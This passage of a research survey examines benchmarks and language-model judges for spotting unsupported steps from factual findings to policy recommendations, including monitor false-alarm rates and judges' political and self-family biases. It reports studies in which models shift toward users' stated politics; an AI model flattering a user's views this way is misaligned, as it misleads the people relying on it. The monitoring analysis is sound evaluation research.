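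*ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses formal verification to test whether a model's explanation supports the label it chose. The study covered 15 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, and used 107 statements from LOGIC-Climate, a climate-change companion to LOGIC. For each statement, each model proposed up to three fallacies and explained its choices. A program translated each explanation into code for Lean 4, a proof checker, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to four attempts to repair code that failed.

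Depending on the model, 90% to 98% of the proposed labels ended up with an explanation that passed, but only 18% to 23% matched a human label. The match rate is low partly because of the scoring. GPT-5 proposed 290 labels for the 107 statements. Most statements had only one human label and none had more than three, so even if GPT-5 had found every human label, at most about 58% of its proposals could have matched.

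The high pass rate is even less informative. In one example, a model labels "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now" as a faulty generalization. The Lean code contains a rule that a claim is a faulty generalization if the evidence is vague, the claim is unspecific and the conclusion is broad. It also assumes that all three conditions hold. Lean confirms that the label follows, but the model supplied both the rule and the conditions, much like adding a trivial conditional to the curfew argument. Huang and colleagues state that a pass does not show whether the original argument is valid. A model could just as easily write a rule that every argument ending in "should" is a naturalistic fallacy, and Lean would accept the resulting proof.

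### Resisting a fallacious argument

Classifying fallacies is different from resisting them. LoFa tests resistance with 1,952 factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. A model first has to answer correctly and then hold out against a bare false claim, for instance that the answer is silicon. After that it reads up to three arguments for the false claim, all using the same one of ten fallacies, and answers the question again after each. The score after k arguments is:

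LFR@k = items the model has still not answered wrongly / items that passed both opening checks

An uncertain answer counts as resistance. Shen and colleagues tested six models between May and July 2025. On one set of questions, the average score after three arguments was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B, 71% for GPT-4 and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. On a set of yes/no questions, GPT-4 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, at 91% compared with 79%.

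GPT-4 did worst against appeals to authority, scoring only 39% on the first set. Asking it to reason step by step raised its scores for most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its score for appeals to authority by about 2. These results are a reason to check whether a judge model becomes more lenient when an argument for a policy cites a respected source, although newer models may behave differently.

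LoFa is a poor guide to how models respond to unsupported steps from sound findings. Shen and colleagues wrote its arguments by combining true facts from Wikipedia with "pseudo-facts" that another model invented. A model that changes its answer may have accepted the invented evidence and reasoned correctly from it. In the curfew argument, by contrast, the evidence is true and only the step from it is in doubt.

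Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided policy questions. An earlier test had used topics such as whether the school day should be longer, and they object that when a model changes its answer on such a topic, nobody can tell whether it has made a mistake. This is a fair objection to scoring a model by its conclusion. A benchmark can avoid the problem by assessing whether the argument supports its conclusion, which doesn't require deciding whether the school day should be longer.

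### From a real study to a false claim

Missci comes closest of the benchmarks to the structure of the curfew argument. Each item starts with an accurate premise from a real study and ends with a false claim that people have used the study to support, and connecting the two requires a fallacious premise. For example, a study found that chloroquine reduced infection with SARS-CoV-1 in laboratory cells, and people cited it as proof that the related drug hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. To get from the study to the claim, someone has to assume that what works in cells works in patients and that SARS-CoV-1 and the virus that causes COVID-19 respond alike.

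Glockner and colleagues describe each gap with three parts: the relevant context from the study (s), the fallacious premise that bridges the gap (p̄) and the type of fallacy (f). If p₀ is the accurate premise and c̄ is the false claim, the complete argument is:

{p₀, p̄₁, …, p̄ₙ} ⇒ c̄

The arrow means strong support, because studies rarely entail a claim. In the test, a model receives the claim, the accurate premise and the context for one gap, and has to write the fallacious premise and name its type. Glockner and colleagues tried two models and found GPT-4's results promising, though the task was difficult. In a follow-up called MissciPlus, the same group linked the gaps to passages from the original studies, so that researchers can also test how well a system finds the relevant context.

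Missci's annotators reconstructed 184 arguments, with 435 gaps in reasoning, from articles by Health Feedback, an organisation that has scientists review health claims. Agreement between annotators on the type of fallacy was 0.52 (alpha), and on average a single annotator found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version. Some disagreements were harmless, because two premises can fill the same gap and Missci accepts either. For instance, somebody who applies a finding about the virus's spike protein to COVID-19 vaccines may have assumed that the viral and vaccine proteins behave alike, or may never have distinguished between them.

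This format would need only small changes to accommodate a policy:

| Part | Missci item | Item with a policy conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate premise | Chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection. | A night-time driving curfew prevents 3 serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers. |
| Context | The experiments used cells. | The curfew keeps all 10,000 teenagers off the road at night. |
| Conclusion | Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. | The state should impose a curfew. |
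| Missing premise | What works in cells works in patients. | Preventing 3 serious injuries justifies restricting 10,000 teenagers. |
| Problem with the premise | Cell experiments don't establish it. | People who accept the finding disagree about it. |

The last row would change how researchers build the data. In Missci, an expert can point to a passage in the study that undermines the missing premise. No passage in a study of curfews can show how many injuries justify a restriction, so the annotators would have to find out whether likely readers accept the premise. The data would also need to include sound arguments. Every claim in Missci is inaccurate, and the task always presents a gap to fill. A model trained on such items might learn to produce a "fallacious premise" for any recommendation, including the one about boiling water.

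### Matched pairs

A direct test of whether a system detects the unsupported step would use pairs of arguments with the same accurate finding and the same policy, differing only in whether they state the bridge premise. If a system flags only the version without the premise, its decision must depend on the added sentence. It might still depend on something superficial, such as the sentence's length or the word "should", so each pair needs further versions to rule this out.

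| Added to the curfew argument | Correct response | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flag | Whether the system notices the leap |
| "The state should restrict night driving whenever this prevents at least 3 serious injuries a year per 10,000 drivers." | Leave | Whether it recognises a sufficient premise |
| "Preventing serious injuries is good." | Flag | Whether any value statement satisfies it |
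| "The medical association says the state should restrict night driving whenever this prevents serious injuries." | Flag | Whether it mistakes a reported rule for the writer's own |
| "Hospitals recorded the injuries over three years and reported them to the state." | Flag | Whether a longer argument satisfies it |

The test also needs everyday advice that should get the same response whether or not the premise is stated. "The pan is on fire, so you should turn off the gas" is fine with or without the added statement that people should put out kitchen fires. A system that flags the shorter version has learned to flag every unstated premise.

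The fairest score is the share of pairs in which both responses are correct. Suppose a system flags a share a of the arguments without the premise and a share b of those with it, and its two responses are independent. Then:

pair score = a(1 − b)

A system that flags everything would get half of the individual arguments right but score zero on pairs, where it must judge both versions correctly. One that flags at random half the time would score 25% on pairs. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, the model that acted as adjudicator upheld nearly every charge of this kind, and it would score close to zero on pairs if it did the same here. GPT-4's 87.7% on the individual arguments in FALLACIES could mean it got both versions right in anywhere from 75% to 88% of pairs, depending on how many of its errors fell in the same pairs.

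FALLACIES has only ten pairs for the naturalistic fallacy. If a model got 8 of 10 right, the 95% interval for its true rate would be about 44% to 97%. With 160 of 200 right, it would be about 74% to 85%. The students who corrected the faulty arguments could also change the conclusion instead of the premises. For example, they corrected an argument that something often seen during rainstorms must cause floods by concluding only that it can be seen during floods. A naturalistic fallacy repaired that way would end in a descriptive statement, and a model could tell the two versions apart just by looking for "ought".

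Researchers would have to ask supporters and opponents of each policy whether they accept the missing premises, to check that those premises are disputed. If the answers varied, researchers could make flagging optional, as MAFALDA does. They should also include arguments for and against each policy. A system that flags the argument for the curfew should also flag "A curfew costs 10,000 teenagers 500,000 hours a year, so the state should not impose one". If it flags only one, it may be reacting to the conclusion rather than the missing premise.

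A system with a perfect score on two-sentence arguments might still fail on longer texts. In an 800-word article, the finding may be in the second paragraph, the bridge premise in the fifth and the recommendation in the headline. Researchers could place both versions of each pair in such articles and ask the system to quote the finding, the recommendation and any premise that connects them. The quotations would show whether the system had found the unsupported step or had flagged the article for some other reason.

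## Language models as judges and monitors of normative arguments

Nobody has yet tested language models on matched pairs, so the most direct evidence of how well they judge a step from "is" to "ought" comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 arguments about subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and experts rated each one. Cooper and colleagues chose to rate critiques because questions such as whether utilitarianism is true have no answer key, but people who disagree about the answer can often agree on whether an objection is good.

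### The Aunt Dahlia argument

One argument in the dataset is supposed to derive an "ought" from two facts. Its characters come from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look descriptive. According to one critique, the argument still doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because the first premise "already contains an 'ought'". Three experts scored this critique 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 overall, out of 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9.

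The critique fails because the first premise only reports a belief. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can agree that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise.

A better critique, which the same experts scored 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00, is that the second premise implies a normative claim. The argument works only if "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs" includes her moral beliefs, and the premise then implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. We can check this by supposing that Bertie has no duty to marry Madeline while all the facts, including what Aunt Dahlia believes, stay the same. The first premise is still true, but the second is now false. The second premise also implies the factual claim that her beliefs about the weather are true, so it is a mixed sentence, like the ones in Prior's dilemma.

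Opus 4's explanation of its score is fluent and almost right. The model described the first premise as "grammatically descriptive" but wrote that it "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but consider it fairly typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Techniques such as putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

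The same mistake could mislead readers of a policy argument such as "The medical association believes the state should impose a curfew, and the association is always right, so the state should impose one." A monitor that made Opus 4's mistake would direct readers to the first clause, which accurately reports the association's belief, and miss the second, which contains the disputed value premise.

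### How well models rank critiques

Cooper and colleagues measured how often models go wrong by using pairs of critiques of the same argument. A model loses nothing if it ranks the two in the same order as the main rater, Emery Cooper. If it reverses them, it loses the difference between her scores. She gave the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.00 and 1.00, so a model that prefers the bad one loses a full point. A model that reverses two critiques she scored 0.45 and 0.43 loses only 0.02. The table shows the average loss over 856 pairs for a few of the models.

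| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings should incur about half the maximum possible loss, so these losses are out of a maximum of about 0.35 and are not percentages of wrong answers. GPT-5's loss was roughly 23% of that maximum. This is much better than chance, but GPT-5 still ranked a considerable number of critiques in the wrong order.

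Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered the loss of Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, while that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 0.111. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

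All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models from the same company usually ranked critiques better than older ones, so current models probably make fewer mistakes. It is hard to say how many fewer, partly because the scores may overstate how well models judge reasoning. Most of the model-written critiques are weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score quite well by recognising whether a model or a researcher wrote a critique.

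The experts also disagreed with one another. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on a measure that combines all the ratings, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. In a separate test with 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained after the raters spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences in meetings. Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail in a critique. In one case, raters agreed closely on a critique's strength but disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This suggests that people who disagree about a curfew could agree on whether an argument for it leaves something out, although six raters from one project are a small sample.

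### Using a norm once it is stated

A judge also has to recognise when a stated value premise does support the conclusion. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on inferences with words such as "must" and "may". Some of their problems have the same form as a curfew argument with its bridge premise added:

- Valid: If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments. She is a first-year student. So she must submit assignments.
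- Invalid: If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments. She is not a first-year student. So she does not have to submit assignments.

The second argument is invalid because another rule might require older students to submit assignments too. GPT-4o, the best of the five models, answered 78% of such problems correctly when given only instructions, and 92% when the prompt also included one solved example of each pattern. It did well on arguments like the first but had more trouble with those that contain "not".

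Models also often failed to infer a permission from an obligation. In one problem, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". According to the answer key, the conclusion follows, but GPT-4o answered that it does not. GPT-4o's answer is defensible, because "can choose to" suggests that people may also choose not to. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that the wording explains many of these failures.

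The effect of content is more worrying for a judge of policy arguments. On single-premise problems with no solved examples, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the sentences fitted common sense, 87% when they contained made-up words, and 72% when they contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". The logical patterns were the same in all three groups. A judge with this weakness might accept bad arguments for popular laws and reject good arguments for unpopular ones.

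GPT-4o is long out of date, and the benchmark covers only part of the task. All of its normative problems include a normative premise, so a high score shows that a model can use a bridge premise, but not that it notices when one is missing. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines many argumentation tasks, suggests a similar gap. The models it tests are good at choosing the right warrant from two options, a task Habernal and colleagues introduced in 2018, but have much more trouble rating an argument's quality.

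### Knowing what an argument leaves out

A model can notice that the curfew argument leaves out teenagers' freedom only if it knows that their freedom matters. Models seem to have such knowledge. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ordinary answers to 100 dilemmas, they scored between 68% and 72% against these lists. When they wrote their own lists instead, they covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points.

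Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, captured 86%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either relevant considerations are easy to list, or the judge model credited general points that would fit almost any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a valid argument, and their list-writing task doesn't test the latter. A monitor could still use this knowledge. Before reading an argument for a curfew, it could list the considerations relevant to that decision, then check which ones the argument addresses.

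Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities published between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested the models' moral verdicts, while only 33 asked for a justification. A model can give the accepted verdict for a bad reason, so a high score is weak evidence that it would notice a missing premise. In nearly all the evaluations, the researchers had also picked out the morally relevant details in advance, whereas a monitor reading a long article would have to find them itself.

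*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a judge prompt that comes closer to the task. GPT-4o gives each response a single score from 1 to 5 for whether its reasoning supports its recommendation and whether it deals with the main trade-offs and constraints. The prompt instructs GPT-4o not to reward or penalise a response for its stance. The score is hard to interpret because a response without a value premise could get the same 3 as one that overlooks a practical constraint, so a monitor needs to assess the premise separately.

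### Checks with fixed rules

Some systems use fixed rules for part of the job. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe software in which Claude models carry out a systematic review of medical studies, from the literature search to a draft manuscript. At the end, a program scans the draft for 12 patterns of overclaiming. Three of them come close to the step from fact to recommendation:

| Pattern | Example | What the pattern would miss |
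|---|---|---|
| Recommending a treatment without stating the quality of the evidence | "Clinicians should prescribe" | A recommendation with an evidence rating but no reason to think the benefits outweigh the side effects |
| Treating statistical significance as clinical importance | "Highly significant (p<0.001)", implying a large effect | A large effect that the writer assumes is worth the cost |
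| Emphasising benefits over harms | A long discussion of efficacy with one sentence on safety | A full account of both that never weighs them against each other |

Lin and Yeh have not measured how many overclaims the scan finds or how often it is wrong. They also require a person to decide the interpretation and clinical implications.

He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, propose a stricter check. Their language, LARA, lets researchers or AI agents write an argument as a program that lists its claims, evidence, inferences and known objections. Each kind of defeasible inference can have critical questions that the writer must answer. In their example, anyone who infers from an experiment that a new method works must answer whether the researchers assigned units at random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds elsewhere. If the writer leaves a question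 unanswered, the checker rejects the program and reports which question it was.

He and Liu tested this rule by running 655 programs with and without it. Turning it off let through 18 programs with incomplete arguments. They had planted the defects, so the test shows that the rule works as designed but not how often real arguments are incomplete.

LARA could handle the curfew argument if somebody defined a scheme for policy arguments with the mandatory question "Does the benefit justify the burden?" The argument would fail unless its author added a premise such as "Preventing 3 serious injuries a year justifies restricting 10,000 teenagers" and labeled it as an assumption. The checker would not decide whether the premise is true, but readers could see it and dispute it. If an opponent added a contrary premise and neither side supported its premise further, the checker could mark the claim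 as contested.

The weak point is the translation from ordinary prose, because the checker does not test whether a program matches the article it came from. A language model translating the article could add a missing premise without anyone noticing, and the program would then pass even though the article states no reason for its recommendation.

### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms if most of the arguments it read were sound. Suppose it reads 100,000 arguments, 5% of which contain a descriptive-to-normative leap. If it flags 90% of the arguments with a leap (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others alone (its specificity), it will flag 4,500 arguments with a leap and 9,500 without one.

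| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| No leap | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |

The monitor raises 14,000 flags, and only 4,500 of them, or 32%, are right. If p is the share of arguments with a leap, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then:

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity to 99% increases the share of flags that are right only to 34%, while raising the specificity to 99% increases it to 83%. For 90% of the flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.5%. High specificity is hard to achieve here because so much good advice relies on unstated premises, like the advice to turn off the gas under a burning pan.

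The rates in this example are invented, and the share of correct flags depends heavily on how common leaps are in the monitored text. If 30% of the arguments contained a leap, which might be realistic for campaign leaflets, 79% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

A second judge could review the flags. If it were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently, it would confirm 4,050 of the 4,500 correct flags and 950 of the 9,500 false ones, so 81% of the remaining flags would be correct. It would also discard 450 correct flags. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second judge would remove few of the false flags.

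Reading the writing model's visible reasoning might not help either, because the reasoning may also omit the step from the finding to the recommendation.

### Flagging, stating the premise or rewriting

False alarms matter more for some interventions than for others. A monitor that finds a leap in the curfew argument could flag it, state the missing premise or rewrite the recommendation:

| Intervention | What the reader would see | Harm from a false alarm |
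|---|---|---|
| Flag | "This recommendation does not follow from the finding alone." | The reader doubts a sound argument. |
| State the premise | "This recommendation also assumes that preventing 3 serious injuries a year justifies keeping 10,000 teenagers off the road at night." | The reader spends a few seconds on something obvious. |
| Rewrite | "If preventing these injuries matters more than letting teenagers drive at night, the state should impose a curfew." | The text no longer expresses what its author meant. |

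With 9,500 false alarms for every 4,500 correct ones, an intervention is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct alarm is more than about 2.1 times the harm of a false one. Adding a note that states the premise could plausibly meet this condition. If each unnecessary note took a reader five seconds, all 9,500 would waste about 13 hours, spread over 100,000 arguments.

A flag that doesn't state the missing premise is shorter but less useful. It would be true of nearly all practical advice, and some readers would probably take it to mean that the conclusion is false. Stating the premise can also help the monitor catch its own mistakes. If the premise is "people should put out kitchen fires", the monitor can drop the flag, because no reader would dispute that premise.

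Rewriting is the riskiest option when a person wrote the text. The curfew argument's author made an unconditional recommendation, and the rewrite commits her to much less. Rewriting is easier to justify when a model is revising its own draft and the user can see the change. If the user wants an unconditional recommendation, the model can ask which value the text should rely on instead of choosing one itself.

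The experiments on deontic introduction give some reason to expect that a specific note would work better than a flag alone. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning readers to see the original argument, the flag, the note or the rewritten version. They could then ask every reader what the finding shows and what else someone would have to believe to support a curfew.

### Political leanings in what a judge flags

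A judge model might wrongly classify a missing premise as one that likely readers accept because the premise fits the model's own political leanings, and so flag one side's arguments more often than the other's.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short invented news items, sometimes after the user had expressed a political opinion. Three judge models then checked the comments for four kinds of bias. One of these, "normative bias", resembles the label a detector needs. It means making moral or prescriptive judgements that go beyond the evidence in the news item. In one item, stricter air quality standards are followed by a 22% rise in new renewable energy investment and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. A comment that the standards should stay because investment has risen would be an example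 of normative bias.

When users had stated an opinion, comments with this label tended to be further from the model's usual stance. Models may therefore make more unsupported recommendations when they adapt to a user's politics. However, the same judges assessed both stance and bias, so a comment that seemed slanted might have received both the label and a more extreme stance score.

The label also covers more than leaps from descriptive to normative claims. Any recommendation goes beyond the evidence in some sense, so a comment that openly prioritized clean air over compliance costs could receive the label as easily as one that mentioned no values.

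Judge models seem to have political leanings. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which most leading models leaned left on highly polarised topics, some mildly and others strongly. In other studies it covers, models tended to rate left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones.

The calibration test in *PoliticsBench* (2026) shows how such a lean could affect judging. Three judge models gave average scores of 50.1 to a left-leaning text, −62.3 to a right-leaning one and 15.5 to a balanced one, where positive scores indicate a left lean. The balanced text's score was 35 points from the left-leaning text's and 78 points from the right-leaning text's. The test used only one text of each kind, so this difference may have arisen because the right-leaning text was more extreme. But the judges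 generally agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91), and averaging their scores would not remove any lean they all share.

A monitor can be accurate overall and still have a large political bias. Suppose half of the 100,000 arguments support policies the monitor is biased towards and half support policies it is biased against, with 2,500 unsupported steps in each half.

| | Policies it favours | Policies it opposes | Overall |
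|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Correct flags | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 2,375 | 7,125 | 9,500 |
| All flags | 4,375 | 9,625 | 14,000 |

The overall figures are the same as before, but the monitor flags arguments for policies it opposes 2.2 times as often. Developers would discover this only if they reported accuracy separately for arguments on each side.

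### When the judge shares the writer's values

A monitor may be especially likely to miss a value premise that it shares with the model that wrote the text, because neither treats the premise as needing to be stated. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises research in which judge models favoured text from their own model family. *BiasScope* (2026) describes another known bias, "fallacy-oversight bias", in which a judge looks only at whether the conclusion is correct and overlooks faulty reasoning. A judge might be just as lenient towards faulty reasoning for a conclusion it favours on a question that may have no agreed correct answer, such as whether to impose a curfew.

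A judge's values can determine who wins a debate. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, an empiricist agent and a supernaturalist agent debated whether free will exists. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored arguments on logic alone or on logic and ethics together, but the supernaturalist did better, with similar arguments, when the adjudicator used only a duty-based system of ethics. The researchers chose these standards openly and could compare the results, whereas the values a monitor acquires in training are much harder to see.

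*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, includes several safeguards against a biased judge. The main judge was a Claude model, so the researchers tested no other Anthropic models. They repeated the scoring with GLM-4.7, a judge from a different model family. They also hid the names of the countries and had two people rate 50 pairs of responses without seeing the judges' scores. The two judge models ranked the tested models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference.

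Hiding identities would be harder with policy arguments, because the recommendation usually reveals which side the argument is on. A judge from another model family may also have the same values, as the results in *PoliticsBench* suggest. A better safeguard would be to ask opponents of the recommendations which premises are missing from a sample of flagged and unflagged arguments, and use their answers to correct the monitor.

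### What company guidance asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, since reorganised, gives the general goal of making models useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

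That passage is about obeying instructions, but a similar concern applies to monitors. A company whose monitor blocked or rewrote arguments because of their values would be making moral decisions for a great many people. Adding a note that states the missing premise is less intrusive because readers can decide whether to accept it, although the company still influences which arguments get a note.

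*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong forum post about an earlier version of the Spec, criticises only presenting both sides. It proposes that models explicitly identify empirical claims and value judgements and keep them separate, especially when values conflict. This would help readers see which parts of an answer could be settled by evidence.

Separating facts from value judgements is not enough to repair the curfew argument. A model could write "Fact: a curfew prevents 3 serious injuries a year per 10,000 teenagers. Value judgement: the state should impose one." Both labels would be defensible, but the reader wouldn't learn why preventing those injuries justifies the restriction. The guidance would also have to require models to state the premise that connects the two statements whenever people are likely to dispute it.

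Tests of political even-handedness could also miss unsupported steps from facts to policies. Fu and colleagues modelled their four bias labels on a 2025 OpenAI study of political bias, and three of the four concern whether a response favours one side. A model could argue for the curfew from the injuries it prevents, then against it from the 500,000 hours teenagers would lose. This would give both sides equal space without explaining why either number should decide the matter.
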